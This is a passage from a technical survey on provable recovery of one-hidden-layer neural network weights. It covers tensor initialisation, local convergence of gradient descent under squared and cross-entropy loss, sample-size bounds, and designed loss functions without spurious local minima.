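The complete theorem also covers fewer activations than either step alone, because the tensor step requires a homogeneous activation and the descent step requires a bounded second derivative. The ReLU fails the second condition because of its kink at zero, and the sigmoid isn't homogeneous, so the theorem covers neither. It does cover the squared ReLU, max(0, z)², which Zhong and colleagues use in their experiments.

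Those experiments used five neurons, between 10 and 100 inputs and up to 10,000 examples. A trial counted as a success if every weight vector was within 1% of the truth and every output coefficient was correct. The number of examples needed for ten successes in ten trials grew roughly in proportion to d, as the theory predicts. The conditioning was mild, though, with singular values evenly spaced from 1 to 2, which gives λ ≈ 6.6.

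### ReLUs and noisy labels

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning One-hidden-layer ReLU Networks via Gradient Descent*, extended the method to ReLUs and removed the need for new examples at each step. In their teacher network, every output coefficient is 1, and the labels may contain zero-mean noise.

The second derivative of a ReLU network's loss on a finite sample jumps wherever an example crosses a neuron's kink. The population loss has no such jumps near the teacher because averaging over Gaussian inputs smooths them out. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare gradients, and prove that the sample and population gradients differ by at most about k^2.5 √(d log n/n), times a factor that depends on the size of the weights and the noise. This bound holds at all weights near the teacher simultaneously, including weights that depend on the examples, so gradient descent on the sample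 behaves like gradient descent on the population loss with a small error added at each step.

The starting point must lie within about s_k/(λκ³k²) of the truth, and the number of examples must be at least

λ⁴ κ¹⁰ k⁹ d (‖W‖² + ν²) / s_k²,

times a constant and a logarithm. Here ‖W‖² is the sum of the squares of all the hidden weights and ν measures the noise. The distance to the teacher then shrinks by a constant factor per step until it reaches a floor, which falls like √(d log n/n).

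Such a floor is unavoidable with noisy labels, but its formula contains ‖W‖² + ν², so it remains when the noise is zero, even though the teacher's weights then fit every example exactly. This looks like a weakness of the proof. In their noiseless experiments, Zhang and colleagues counted a run as successful only if the relative error was at most 0.1%, and the success rate depended on the ratio n/d for d = 20, 50 and 100.

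### Cross-entropy and labels of 0 or 1

Squared loss is a natural choice when labels are real numbers. For classification, practitioners usually minimise the cross-entropy, which penalises a student according to the probability it gave to the correct label. Fu, Chi and Liang (2018), in *Guaranteed Recovery of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks via Cross Entropy*, adapted the two-stage method to this loss. In their model the label is 1 with probability

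H(x) = (1/k) Σ σ(w_i·x)

and 0 otherwise, where σ is the sigmoid. The inputs are standard Gaussian, there are no biases, and every output coefficient is known to be 1/k. The loss on one example is −log H(x) if the label is 1 and −log(1 − H(x)) if it is 0, with H computed from the student's weights.

The labels carry much less information than in the regression problem. The probability H(x) might be 0.53 at one input and 0.48 at another, but the learner sees only a 0 or a 1 at each.

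The tensor step needs a change too, because sigmoids aren't homogeneous. The directions come from the third-order moment, as for other odd activations. Fu and colleagues get the lengths from a lower moment, the average of y times x, where neuron i contributes its unit direction multiplied by (1/k) E[σ(sz) z], and s is the length of w_i. This multiplier increases with s, so an estimate of it determines the length. For the sigmoid, E[σ(sz) z] is 0.207 at s = 1 and approaches 0.399 as s grows. The lengths of very long weight vectors are hard to tell apart, because each sigmoid is already almost a step function and lengthening the vector hardly changes it.

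### The trouble with saturation

A network is saturated at an input when H is close to 0 or 1. To see why this matters, compare the gradients. For cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to w_j is

−(1/k) · (y − H)/(H(1 − H)) · σ′(w_j·x) x.

The cross-entropy gradient has a denominator H(1 − H) that the squared-loss gradient lacks. With a single neuron this denominator cancels, because the sigmoid satisfies σ′ = σ(1 − σ) and so σ′(w·x) = H(1 − H). The gradient is then −(y − H)x, as in ordinary logistic regression, whose loss is convex. With several neurons the cancellation is only partial, and the second derivatives contain 1/H² for examples with label 1 and 1/(1 − H)² for examples with label 0. The proof also has to show that the curvature doesn't change too quickly, which brings in cubed denominators such as 1/H³, a factor of a billion at H = 0.001.

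Fu and colleagues deal with this by averaging over the inputs. For a single sigmoid, 1/H = 1 + exp(−w·x), which grows exponentially as w·x becomes more negative. The Gaussian density falls faster than any power of 1/H grows, so the average of any such power is finite. They state that the average of 1/H^z is at most C exp(t²), where t is the length of the longest weight vector and C depends only on z.

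This bound can't hold for every t. With one neuron, the average is at least exp(z²t²/2), which grows faster than C exp(t²) for every z ≥ 2. The theorem still holds because it covers only weight vectors of length at most 1.7, and some finite C is large enough over that range. But the proof uses z = 6, so even at t = 1 the average is at least e^18, or about 66 million.

A more careful argument would avoid this. Before averaging, Fu and colleagues replace the numerators, which contain σ′, with constants. But σ′(w_j·x) is never larger than σ(w_j·x), which is at most kH because H is the average of k such terms, all positive. So σ′(w_j·x)/(kH) never exceeds 1, however small H becomes, and the same is true with 1 − H in place of H. The enormous constant therefore seems to come from the proof and not from cross-entropy itself.

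At the teacher's weights, saturation even helps. The curvature there is

E[(Σ σ′(w_j·x)(u_j·x))² / (k² H(1 − H))].

For the same network, half the mean squared error has the same curvature except that it is not divided by H(1 − H). Since H(1 − H) is at most 1/4, cross-entropy curves at least four times as strongly in every direction. Combined with the lemma of Zhong and colleagues, this gives cross-entropy a curvature of at least 4ρ(s_k)/(k²κ²λ).

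### Using the same examples throughout

Fu and colleagues use the same data set for every step of gradient descent. To justify this, they have to show that the loss on that data set is strongly convex simultaneously at all weights near the teacher's.

They do it with a covering argument. Imagine a fine grid of points filling a ball around the teacher's weights. The ball has dk dimensions, so the number of grid points is exponential in dk. At any one grid point, however, the chance that the sample's curvature is far from the population's falls exponentially as n grows. Once n is somewhat larger than dk, the total chance of failure at any grid point is small. Between grid points the curvature changes little, so the result extends to the whole ball. The largest error in the curvature anywhere in the ball is at most a constant times

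√(dk log n / n).

The sample bound follows almost immediately. The loss stays convex if this error is smaller than the curvature of the population loss, which is about ρ/(k²κ²λ). Solving for n gives the condition in their main theorem:

n ≥ c · d k⁵ log²d · (κ²λ/ρ(s_k))².

The corresponding ball has radius r = (c′/√k) · ρ(s_k)/(κ²λ), where c and c′ are unspecified constants. Inside this ball, gradient descent converges linearly to the only minimum there.

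That minimum isn't exactly at the teacher's weights, because the labels are 0 or 1 and the teacher's predicted probabilities never match them exactly. If the teacher gives probability 0.7 to a label of 1, for example, the difference is 0.3. These differences average to zero over infinitely many examples, but in a finite sample they leave a small non-zero gradient at the teacher's weights, so the minimum is at different weights, where the gradient is zero. With exact real-valued labels, the teacher's output equals the label on every example, so its weights minimise the squared loss on any sample.

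The distance it moves is roughly the leftover gradient divided by the curvature. Fu and colleagues bound the gradient by a constant times k^¼ √(d log n/n), and dividing by the curvature gives an error of at most a constant times

(k^2.25 κ²λ/ρ(s_k)) · √(d log n / n).

To halve the error, the learner needs about four times as many examples. The factor log(1/ε) remains, but only in the number of computation steps. Running gradient descent for longer brings the student closer to the minimum of the loss on the sample, but more data is needed to bring that minimum closer to the teacher.

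### What the bounds come to in numbers

Fu and colleagues summarise their result as n = O(d log²d), treating the number of neurons as a constant. The full formula includes the factor k⁵(κ²λ)², which can be very large. If a network has ten neurons and nine of the singular values are twice the tenth, then κ is only 2, but λ = 2⁹ = 512, and the factor is about 4 × 10¹¹.

The activation adds another large factor. The theorem assumes that no weight vector is longer than 1, so s_k is at most 1. Numerical integration for the sigmoid gives ρ(1) ≈ 0.0021, and ρ is smaller for smaller s. (The table of ρ by Zhong and colleagues gives 0.049 at s = 1, but its sigmoid columns match the hyperbolic tangent instead.) Even in the best case, 1/ρ² multiplies the requirement by more than 200,000.

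The table below compares ten perpendicular unit vectors with ten unit vectors that have the singular values just described. It assumes d = 100 and leaves out the unspecified constants.

| | Perpendicular vectors | Nine singular values twice the tenth |
|---|---|---|
| κ | 1 | 2 |
| λ | 1 | 512 |
| k⁵(κ²λ)² | 10⁵ | 4 × 10¹¹ |
| s_k | 1 | 0.52 |
| ρ(s_k) | 0.0021 | 0.00036 |
| Examples required | 5 × 10¹³ | 7 × 10²¹ |
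| Radius of the convex ball | 7 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |

In both cases the weights have a total length of √10, or about 3.2, so the balls are tiny by comparison. The tensor step has to land inside the ball. Its sample bound is a polynomial in k and κ and doesn't include λ, but in the method of Zhong and colleagues it grows like 1/ε², and ε has to be as small as the ball. So λ also affects how many samples are needed to find a starting point.

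The bound of Zhang and colleagues is worse. In the second case its factor λ⁴κ¹⁰k⁹ is about 7 × 10²².

Fu and colleagues also analyse a simple convolutional network, whose k neurons apply the same weight vector to separate blocks of the input. Both κ and λ disappear from the bound, because the neurons' weight vectors are automatically perpendicular and of equal length. The version of ρ used for this network is also larger, about 0.024 when the shared vector has length 1, because there is only one vector to find and an error in one neuron's weights can't be offset by an error in another's. This reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of about 120 compared with learning separate perpendicular vectors.

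### Does λ reflect a real difficulty?

In *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Near Optimal?*, Zhu, Jeon and Van Roy (2022) found that λ grows exponentially with the number of neurons for random weights as well as specially chosen ones. They computed λ in 1,000 trials, drawing Gaussian weight matrices with twice as many inputs as neurons and absorbing random output coefficients into them. They therefore class the sample bounds of both Zhong and colleagues and Fu and colleagues as exponential. Standard results on random matrices suggest that even without the output coefficients, λ is of the order of 10²² for fifty neurons and a hundred inputs.

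But λ comes from a rather crude step in the proof. The curvature depends on the k numbers w_1·x to w_k·x, which follow a joint Gaussian distribution. Its cloud of points is an ellipsoid with widths s_1 to s_k. If the widths were all equal, the calculation for perpendicular vectors would apply. Zhong and colleagues therefore compare the ellipsoid with a round cloud whose width is s_k, the smallest of them. At every point, the density of the ellipsoid is at least

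s_k^k / (s_1 s_2 ··· s_k) = 1/λ

times the density of the round cloud, so the curvature is at least 1/λ times as large as the round cloud would give. A change of coordinates costs the remaining factor of κ². All three papers use this lemma. It proves that the curvature can't be smaller than the bound, but gives no reason to think that it is anywhere near that small.

The ten-neuron example shows how loose the bound can be. Ten unit vectors at about 94.7° to one another have exactly the singular values in the second column of the table. They are almost perpendicular, so the network should be nearly as easy to learn as one with perpendicular weights. For ReLUs with output coefficients of 1, the averages in the curvature formula have closed forms, which give a smallest curvature of about 0.090, compared with 0.091 for perpendicular vectors. The lemma guarantees only 0.091/2048, or about 0.00004,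 for the ten vectors.

In this case the guaranteed curvature is too small by a factor of about 2,000. A sample bound that depends on the square of κ²λ, like the one for cross-entropy, would be too large by a factor of about four million. Sigmoids would need their own calculation, but the lemma loses the same factor there because it doesn't depend on the activation. Nearly parallel weight vectors flatten the loss, so some dependence on conditioning has to remain, but the exponential dependence on k may well be avoidable.

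### What the experiments tested

Fu and colleagues ran small experiments, all with k = 3. In one set, they tested whether gradient descent reaches the same minimum from different starting points near the teacher. For d = 15, 20 and 25, they ran it from 20 random starting points on each of 50 data sets, with at most 3,500 steps. They counted a data set as a success if the standard deviation of the 20 results was at most 10⁻⁴. The success rate rose towards 1 as the number of examples grew.

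This criterion measures only whether the runs agree with one another, so twenty runs that all ended at the same wrong point would still count as a success.

Another set of experiments measured the distance to the teacher for d = 20, 35 and 50. The error fell with n at about the predicted rate. But each run began within 10% of the truth, relative to the norm of the weights. Choosing such a start requires knowing the answer, and it is also much farther away than the theorem allows, unless the unspecified constant is large. For the ten perpendicular vectors in the table, 10% would be a distance of 0.32, while the proven radius is 0.0007 times the constant. So the region in which gradient descent works is probably much larger than the proof suggests.

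Fu and colleagues' theorem covers both the tensor initialisation and the gradient descent that follows it, but the experiments they report test only the descent.

For squared loss, both of the other papers compared tensor and random starts. With d = 10, k = 5 and 10,000 examples, Zhong and colleagues found that the tensor start gave the fastest convergence. Gradient descent also converged from random hidden weights when given the correct output coefficients, but not when both layers started at random. Zhang and colleagues, who fixed all output coefficients at 1, found that both starts eventually led to fast convergence, with the tensor start ahead early on. Each comparison used a single small setting, but the results suggest that much of the tensor step's benefit comes from finding the signs of the output coefficients.

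### Later work on cross-entropy

Some more recent theory of cross-entropy concerns training and prediction rather than recovering a teacher's weights. *Convergence of Large-Stepsize SGD for the Cross-entropy Loss via Stochastic Lyapunov Stability* (2026) studies stochastic gradient descent with large steps on two-layer networks. *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (2026) covers both squared loss and cross-entropy, for networks with very many neurons trained by idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

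In *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025), the loss is again nearly convex in a ball, but the ball surrounds the random starting point instead of the teacher. If the network is wide enough, its output is almost a linear function of the weights throughout that ball. The departure from linearity shrinks like the width to the power −1/6, up to logarithmic factors, so halving it takes a network about 64 times as wide. Training starts inside the ball, so this approach needs no tensor step to get there. But the weights stay close to their random initial values, and the guarantee covers the classifier's predictions, not finding a teacher.

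## Designing a loss function with no bad local minima

The guarantees for gradient descent in the last section all depend on starting near a solution. Ge and colleagues allow any starting point and change the loss function so that it has no bad local minima where gradient descent could get stuck. They based their design on a formula for the ordinary squared loss.

### The squared loss, degree by degree

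Suppose the teacher has unit weight vectors w_i and output coefficients a_i, and the student has unit weight vectors v_j and output coefficients â_j. The population squared loss is the average of (ŷ − y)², where ŷ is the student's output. Multiplying out the square leaves averages of products of two neurons. By the Hermite identity from the first section, for any unit vectors u and v,

E[σ(u·x) σ(v·x)] = Σ c_m² (u·v)^m.

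Since (u·v)^m is the inner product of u^⊗m and v^⊗m, the teacher-teacher, student-student and teacher-student products combine at every degree into a single squared distance:

E[(ŷ − y)²] = Σ c_m² ‖Σ a_i w_i^⊗m − Σ â_j v_j^⊗m‖² + constant.

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries, and the constant is the variance of the label noise. Minimising the squared loss therefore means decomposing the teacher's tensors of every order at once, using the same set of vectors.

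The weights c_m² are very uneven. For the ReLU, they are 0.159, 0.25 and 0.080 at degrees 0, 1 and 2, almost 98% of the total, but only 0.0066 at degree 4. The terms at degrees 0 to 2 are a number, a vector and a matrix, so the individual neurons can be identified only from the higher-degree terms, which have the remaining 2% or so of the weight. A student can match the heavily weighted terms while its vectors are still mixtures of the teacher's. Improving the match at degree 4 may then require making it worse at degree 1 or 2, which is one way a local minimum can arise.

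### Ordinary training fails on an easy-looking teacher

Ge and colleagues tested the squared loss on a teacher network that should be about as easy to learn as possible. It had 50 inputs and 50 ReLU neurons, with perpendicular weight vectors, output coefficients of 1 and no label noise. They trained a student with the same architecture by SGD, using 256 new examples at every step, so it could not overfit.

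None of the five runs found the teacher. The error stopped falling after about 10,000 steps, and from then on Ge and colleagues divided the step size by four every 5,000 steps. The step size was below 10⁻⁹ for the last 5,000 steps, so random fluctuations in SGD didn't cause the remaining error. They plot this error but don't give its numerical value. They also report that the failure occurs when the student knows the correct output coefficients. In the much smaller test by Zhong and colleagues, with five neurons, that knowledge was enough for gradient descent to succeed from random hidden weights. Ge and colleagues later added a run with sigmoid neurons, which failed in a similar way.

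They conclude that the squared loss has spurious local minima. The experiment suggests this but doesn't prove it, because a run with a tiny step size also stops moving on a plateau or near a saddle point (where the gradient is zero but some direction still leads downhill).

### Keeping only degrees 2 and 4

The first repair is simple. Leave the labels alone, but replace the student's activation with

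γ(z) = c_2 h_2(z) + c_4 h_4(z),

which for the ReLU is about −0.017z⁴ + 0.299z² − 0.249. The student's output now has no components at any other degree, so the teacher's components at those degrees only add a constant to the loss. What remains is

c_2² ‖Σ a_i w_i² − Σ â_j v_j²‖² + c_4² ‖Σ a_i w_i⁴ − Σ â_j v_j⁴‖² + constant,

where the powers stand for tensor powers. The matrix term helps to locate the subspace that the weight vectors span, and the fourth-order term separates the vectors within it.

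On the same 50-neuron teacher, SGD with this loss converged to the correct weights. It used batches of 8,192 examples and rescaled the student's vectors to length 1 after each step. Ge and colleagues mention in a footnote that the activation |z|/2 also works. This activation keeps every even degree of the ReLU and drops only the linear part, so the degree-1 term may be causing most of the trouble.

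The error measure used to judge success combines two errors. One measures whether every student vector is close to some teacher vector, and the other measures whether every teacher vector is close to some student vector. The printed formula takes the smaller of the two when it should take the larger, so it would give zero even if all 50 student neurons copied the same teacher neuron. The result for the degree-2-and-4 loss still holds because the loss also reached its known minimum.

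Ge and colleagues conjectured but couldn't prove that this loss has no spurious local minima when the teacher's parameters are in general position, meaning free of special coincidences.

### The conjecture still looks open

No proof or counterexample seems to have appeared, although several papers come close. Sanjabi, Baharlouei and colleagues (2019), in *When Does Non-Orthogonal Tensor Decomposition Have No Spurious Local Minima?*, give a positive result for fourth-order tensors alone. It requires the largest coefficient to be less than 5/4 times the smallest and the components to be nearly perpendicular.

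The negative results concern other losses or special teachers. In *Symmetry Breaking in Symmetric Tensor Decomposition*, Arjevani, Bruna and colleagues (2021) ran gradient descent on the squared distance to a third-order tensor with 12 perpendicular components in 12 dimensions, and found spurious minima with a loss of 1/2. But their loss had no matrix term, and they left tensors of even order to future work. *Beyond Lazy Training for Over-parameterized Tensor Decomposition* (2020) constructs a tensor whose squared loss has a spurious local minimum even when the student has extra components, but a tensor built for that purpose needn't be in general position.

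The question still appears to be open, although a recent textbook could suggest otherwise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) states informally, without proof, a theorem that the degree-2-and-4 loss has no spurious local minima if the output coefficients are non-negative. This closely matches what Ge and colleagues proved about a different loss, so it is probably a mix-up. *Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks* (Arjevani, 2025) still lists teacher-student problems with higher activation degrees as future work.

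Even a proof of the conjecture wouldn't guarantee fast training. When the teacher has one neuron and the student has an output coefficient of 0 and a vector perpendicular to the teacher's, the gradient is zero and no direction has negative curvature, yet the point isn't a minimum. If the student's vector tilts by a small amount s towards the teacher's while its coefficient rises to a_1s², the loss falls by an amount of order s⁴. Gradient descent can take a very long time to leave such a point. Arjevani and Vinograd (2023), in *Symmetry & Critical Points for Symmetric Tensor Decomposition Problems*, found infinite families of similarly flat saddle points in the pure tensor problem.

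The idea of combining two degrees has held up better. *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models* (Lee, 2024) shows that when the teacher has k perpendicular directions, SGD can use the degree-2 part to find the subspace they span and a higher degree L to find the directions themselves. This takes about dk^(L−1) examples, compared with about kd^(L−1) using degree L alone. With d = 100, k = 10 and L = 4, that is 10⁵ instead of 10⁷, ignoring constants and logarithms. *Learning Over-Parametrized Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks beyond NTK* (2020) analyses gradient descent for larger students in similar stages, with degrees 0 and 2 dominating before degree 4 matters. Both results follow the path of training, so they don't rule out bad minima elsewhere.

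### Building a loss that can be analysed

Ge and colleagues couldn't analyse the degree-2-and-4 loss, so they designed another, G, which has three terms. G is easiest to follow when k = d and the teacher's vectors are perpendicular. It doesn't include the student's output coefficients, which the learner finds afterwards.

The pairwise term keeps the student's vectors apart:

P = Σ_i a_i Σ_{j≠l} (w_i·v_j)² (w_i·v_l)².

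If every a_i is positive, P is positive whenever two student vectors overlap with the same teacher vector, so it can be zero only when each teacher vector overlaps with at most one student vector. With d unit vectors on each side, the student's vectors must then equal the teacher's, up to order and sign. If some a_i were negative, P would decrease when several student vectors overlapped with the i-th teacher vector.

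When all the a_i are equal, P has no bad local minima on unit vectors. This is partly because P is a quadratic function of each student vector when the others are fixed. Minimising a quadratic function over unit vectors is an eigenvector problem, which has no bad local minima.

With unequal coefficients this can fail, and it does once the largest is more than twice the smallest. Ge and colleagues give an example with four teacher vectors, e_1 to e_4. Let their coefficients be 1, 2.1, 2.1 and 2.1, and suppose the student has

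v_1 = v_2 = e_1, v_3 = e_2, v_4 = (e_3 + e_4)/√2.

Two student neurons duplicate e_1, while v_4 is split between e_3 and e_4. Turning v_1 towards e_3 by a small angle t reduces its overlap with v_2, which lowers the loss by about t², counting each pair once. But v_1 now overlaps with v_4 on e_3. Since v_4 has a squared overlap of ½ with e_3, this adds 2.1 × ½ × t² = 1.05t² to the loss, which is more than the reduction. Turning towards e_4 adds the same amount, and turning towards e_2 adds 2.1t². None of these turns lowers the loss overall, so the student is stuck. If the three larger coefficients were below 2, turning towards e_3 would lower the loss.

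At this minimum, rotating v_4 between e_3 and e_4 leaves P unchanged, so minimising P does not make v_4 rotate. But once v_4 has rotated only 1.4° towards e_3, moving v_1 towards e_4 lowers P.

The fourth-power term does:

−μ Σ_i a_i Σ_j (w_i·v_j)⁴.

If v_4 is at an angle θ from e_3 towards e_4, its contribution is −2.1μ(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ). This is the fourth-order function from the tensor example with its sign reversed, so it is lowest at 0° and 90°. v_4 therefore moves to one of the two teacher vectors and leaves the other free for v_1.

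The weight μ has to be small because the fourth-power term does not keep the student's vectors apart. If μ were too large, they could all converge to the same teacher neuron.

Finally, a norm penalty λ Σ_j (‖v_j‖² − 1)² keeps the student's vectors close to length 1, so the learner doesn't have to rescale them after each step. The complete loss is

G = √6 |c_4| P − (μ|c_4|/√24) Σ_{i,j} a_i (w_i·v_j)⁴ + λ Σ_j (‖v_j‖² − 1)².

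### What the theorem guarantees

Let r be the ratio of the largest to the smallest output coefficient. The theorem assumes perpendicular weight vectors, k = d, positive coefficients and c_4 ≠ 0. It also requires μ ≤ c/r and λ ≥ a_max/c, where a_max is the largest coefficient and c = 0.01 is small enough. Then:

- The local minima of G are exactly the points where the student's vectors are the teacher's, up to order, sign and a slight change in length. They are all global minima.
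- At every saddle point, some direction has curvature of −τ or lower, where τ = c·min{μa_min/(rd), λ} and a_min is the smallest coefficient.
- Any point with a gradient of size at most ε and no curvature below −τ is close to one of these minima. The error in each entry is at most of order ε/(|c_4|a_min).

The short statement of the theorem has the inequality for saddle points backwards, but the detailed version is correct. The condition on saddle points matters because SGD can reliably escape a saddle whose downhill curvature is strong enough. Ge and colleagues deduce that SGD with new examples at every step gets within ε of a global minimum in time polynomial in d and 1/ε.

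The proof has two steps. The first holds every student vector fixed except one. If that vector overlaps with two teacher vectors, shifting weight from one to the other is a direction of negative curvature because of the fourth-power term. At a local minimum, each student vector therefore points along a single teacher vector. The second step rules out duplicates. If two student vectors point along the same teacher vector, some other teacher vector has no student vector pointing along it. Moving one of the duplicates towards that teacher vector lowers the loss, so this can't be a local minimum either.

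The guaranteed curvature at saddle points is very weak. For the 50-neuron ReLU teacher, the detailed version of the theorem allows μ = 0.12 and λ = 0.8, which gives τ of about 4 × 10⁻⁷. The norm penalty has curvature of about 6, so the step size can't be much more than 0.3. At that step size, a small displacement from the saddle could take about eight million steps to grow by a factor of e. This is a worst-case bound, and G did much better in simulation.

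### Estimating G from the labels

The formula for G contains the teacher's weights, which the learner doesn't know. But every term except the norm penalty is a degree-4 Hermite moment in disguise. Define

ψ(v, x) = (v·x)⁴/24 − ‖v‖²(v·x)²/4 + ‖v‖⁴/8.

For a unit vector this is the fourth Hermite polynomial of v·x divided by 24, and the other factors extend it to vectors of any length. Then

E[y ψ(v, x)] = (c_4/√24) Σ a_i (w_i·v)⁴,

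which supplies the fourth-power term. The pairwise term uses the identity (p + q)⁴ + (p − q)⁴ − 2p⁴ − 2q⁴ = 12p²q². Set

φ(v, u, x) = ψ(v + u, x) + ψ(v − u, x) − 2ψ(v, x) − 2ψ(u, x).

Then E[y φ(v, u, x)] = √6 c_4 Σ a_i (w_i·v)²(w_i·u)². Multiplied out,

φ(v, u, x) = ½‖v‖²‖u‖² + (v·u)² − ½‖u‖²(v·x)² − ½‖v‖²(u·x)² − 2(v·u)(v·x)(u·x) + ½(v·x)²(u·x)².

Where Ge and colleagues first define φ, they print a plus sign in front of 2(v·u)(v·x)(u·x). Their later derivation has the correct minus. An easy check is to suppose every label is 1, in which case the average of φ has to be zero. For unit vectors the version with the plus sign averages 4(v·u)². (They also print the constants √6 and 1/√24 at twice their correct values. This is harmless, since it has the same effect as halving λ.)

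The learner estimates G by averaging y times these polynomials over the examples, multiplying by the sign of c_4 (−1 for the ReLU), and adding the norm penalty.

Once the weight vectors are known up to sign, the output coefficients are easy to find. For ReLUs with perpendicular weight vectors, the average of 2y(v_j·x) is a_i if v_j = w_i and −a_i if v_j = −w_i. Since a_i is positive, a negative average means that v_j has the wrong sign.

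### The price in examples

On the 50-neuron ReLU teacher, SGD on G found the correct weights. The error rose and fell along the way, which Ge and colleagues attribute to the student approaching a saddle point before moving on to a minimum. The three losses needed very different amounts of data. The step counts in the table are approximate and come from the plotted runs.

| Loss | Batch size | Steps | Fresh examples | Found the teacher? |
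|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared loss, ReLU student | 256 | 50,000 | 1.3 × 10⁷ | No |
| Degrees 2 and 4 only | 8,192 | 300,000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | Yes |
| G | 262,144 | 80,000 | 2.1 × 10¹⁰ | Yes |

Twenty billion examples is a lot for a network with 2,500 hidden weights. Ge and colleagues say that G needs large batches because its gradient estimates are noisy. By a rough calculation, the pairwise term rises by only about 0.4 if two student neurons duplicate each other, but near the solution, one example's contribution to the estimate of that term has a standard deviation of well over 1,000. Averaging over a batch of 262,144 divides this by 512, which still leaves an error of more than 2. Subtracting the average label from every y first would remove most of this noise without changing the expected result, because a constant label contributes zero on average.

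Some of the noise would remain even at the solution, because the gradient of G is zero there only on average, unlike that of the squared loss with exact labels. The error therefore shrinks like 1/√n, as it does for tensor methods.

Ge and colleagues also prove that the theorem's conclusions about approximate minima hold for a finite sample. The number of examples must be at least some polynomial in d, r and 1/ε, which they don't specify and didn't try to optimise. Their proof requires the sample's curvature to be within τ/2 of the population's for all student vectors of length up to 2. In the 50-neuron case, one second derivative of the estimate can have a standard deviation of around 500 per example, so estimating it to within 2 × 10⁻⁷ would take several times 10¹⁸ examples. The proof is evidently far from tight, since the simulation succeeded with far fewer.

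### Weight vectors that aren't perpendicular

For weight vectors that are linearly independent but not perpendicular, Ge and colleagues change only the norm penalty. It becomes

λ Σ_j (Σ_i a_i (w_i·v_j)² − 1)²,

so it measures the length of v_j by its overlaps with the teacher's vectors. A linear change of coordinates turns the new loss into G with perpendicular vectors √a_i Wᵀw_i and coefficients 1/a_i, where W is the whitening matrix of M = Σ a_i w_i w_iᵀ. An invertible change of coordinates can't create or destroy local minima, so the theorem carries over. NN-LIFT uses the same change of coordinates, but it has to estimate W and apply it. Here W appears only in the proof.

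Each student vector v_j now ends up perpendicular to all but one of the teacher's vectors, rather than matching one of them. Suppose the teacher has two weight vectors at 0° and 60° with coefficients of 1. Apart from the small effect of μ, the student's vectors end up at −30° and 90° (or the opposite directions), with length 1/sin 60° ≈ 1.15. To recover the teacher, the learner inverts and transposes the matrix of student vectors. The rows of the result are close to √a_i w_i, up to order and sign.

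This method is more sensitive to noise when neurons are nearly parallel. If the angle between the two weight vectors is 1°, the student's vectors have to grow to length 57. The polynomials φ and ψ have degree 4 in the student's vectors, so the noise in the estimate can grow by a factor of up to 57⁴, or about 10⁷. Inverting the matrix also magnifies errors.

The new penalty contains the square of a degree-2 moment, and squaring a noisy average gives a result that is too high on average. The learner therefore multiplies estimates from two independent examples instead. This step requires c_2 to be non-zero, a condition that is missing from the theorem but that the ReLU satisfies.

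If there are fewer neurons than inputs (k < d), the student's vectors can have components outside the span of the teacher's vectors without affecting any of these terms. Adding a small penalty on Σ_j ‖v_j‖² removes these components. The theorems for non-perpendicular vectors and for k < d concern the population loss. Ge and colleagues state their finite-sample theorem only for perpendicular vectors with k = d.

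### How restrictive the conditions are

The method depends on the output coefficients being positive. Positive coefficients keep P from rewarding duplicates. They also make M positive definite on the span of the weight vectors, so that W exists, and let the learner recover the signs of those vectors. Ge and colleagues leave mixed signs to future work. Zhao notes that the hard examples behind some lower bounds for learning these networks depend on positive and negative coefficients cancelling each other.

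The condition c_4 ≠ 0 allows ReLUs but rules out sigmoids without biases, even though the squared loss also failed for sigmoids in the experiments. The proof also relies on whitening, which limits the method to k ≤ d.

The estimates of G depend on Gaussian inputs. If the inputs are Gaussian but correlated, the learner can correct for the correlation by rescaling them. For other distributions, the polynomials φ and ψ no longer isolate the right terms. *Learning One-hidden-layer Neural Networks under General Input Distributions* (2018) replaces them with functions suited to the distribution and keeps the same three-term design.

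## Inputs that are not Gaussian, and inputs the learner chooses

Every tensor estimate and designed loss described so far depends on the input density through its score functions. Knowing the density up to a constant factor is enough, since the factor cancels. Janzamin and colleagues point out that people who design polls or drug trials choose the input distribution and so know it. In most other applications, the learner has to estimate the density or use a method that requires less information about it.

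### The cost of estimating a score function

Estimating the score function is manageable when a few parameters describe the input density. If each input comes from one of two Gaussians with identity covariance, the score function at x is an average of the two Gaussians' score functions, weighted by the probability that x came from each. The learner only has to estimate the means and the proportions. *Learning and generalization of one-hidden-layer neural networks, going beyond standard Gaussian data* (Li, Zhang and Wang, 2022) proves that training on inputs from a Gaussian mixture converges linearly to a critical point with a guaranteed generalisation error. It also shows how the mixture affects the number of examples needed.

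Score functions are much harder to estimate when the form of the input density is unknown. In *Learning One-hidden-layer Neural Networks under General Input Distributions*, Gao, Makkuva and colleagues fit a polynomial of degree p to the log-density around each input, giving the most weight to nearby inputs. The coefficients estimate the derivatives of the log-density, which are combined to form the score functions. For example, if g is the gradient of the log-density and G is its matrix of second derivatives, the second-order score function is ggᵀ + G. This step needs only unlabelled inputs.

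It needs a very large number of them, though. With the best neighbourhood size, the bound on the error in the order-m score function shrinks like

n^(−(p+1−m)/(2p+2+d)).

The table shows how many times more inputs it takes to halve this bound.

| Score function | d = 2 | d = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Third order, p = 3 | 1,024 | 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Fourth order, p = 4 | 4,096 | 1 × 10¹⁸ |
| Fourth order, p = 10 | 11 | 1,250 |

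Raising p helps if the density is smooth enough, but a polynomial of degree 10 in 50 variables has about 75 billion coefficients, and the learner has to fit such a polynomial around every input. A better estimator wouldn't help much either. Gao and colleagues cite Stone's 1980 result that this rate is the best possible for individual derivatives.

### A designed loss for other densities

Given the fourth-order score function, Gao and colleagues build their loss L by replacing the polynomials φ and ψ in the Gaussian loss G with S_4(x), contracted with two student vectors (twice each) or with one student vector (four times). In the population loss, neuron i then has the coefficient

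κ_i = a_i E[σ⁗(w_i·x)],

where σ⁗ is the fourth derivative of the activation. If the κ_i are non-zero and all have the same sign, the weight vectors are perpendicular and k = d, then L has no spurious local minima. With a known score function, this also holds for a finite sample of polynomial size, under some further technical conditions.

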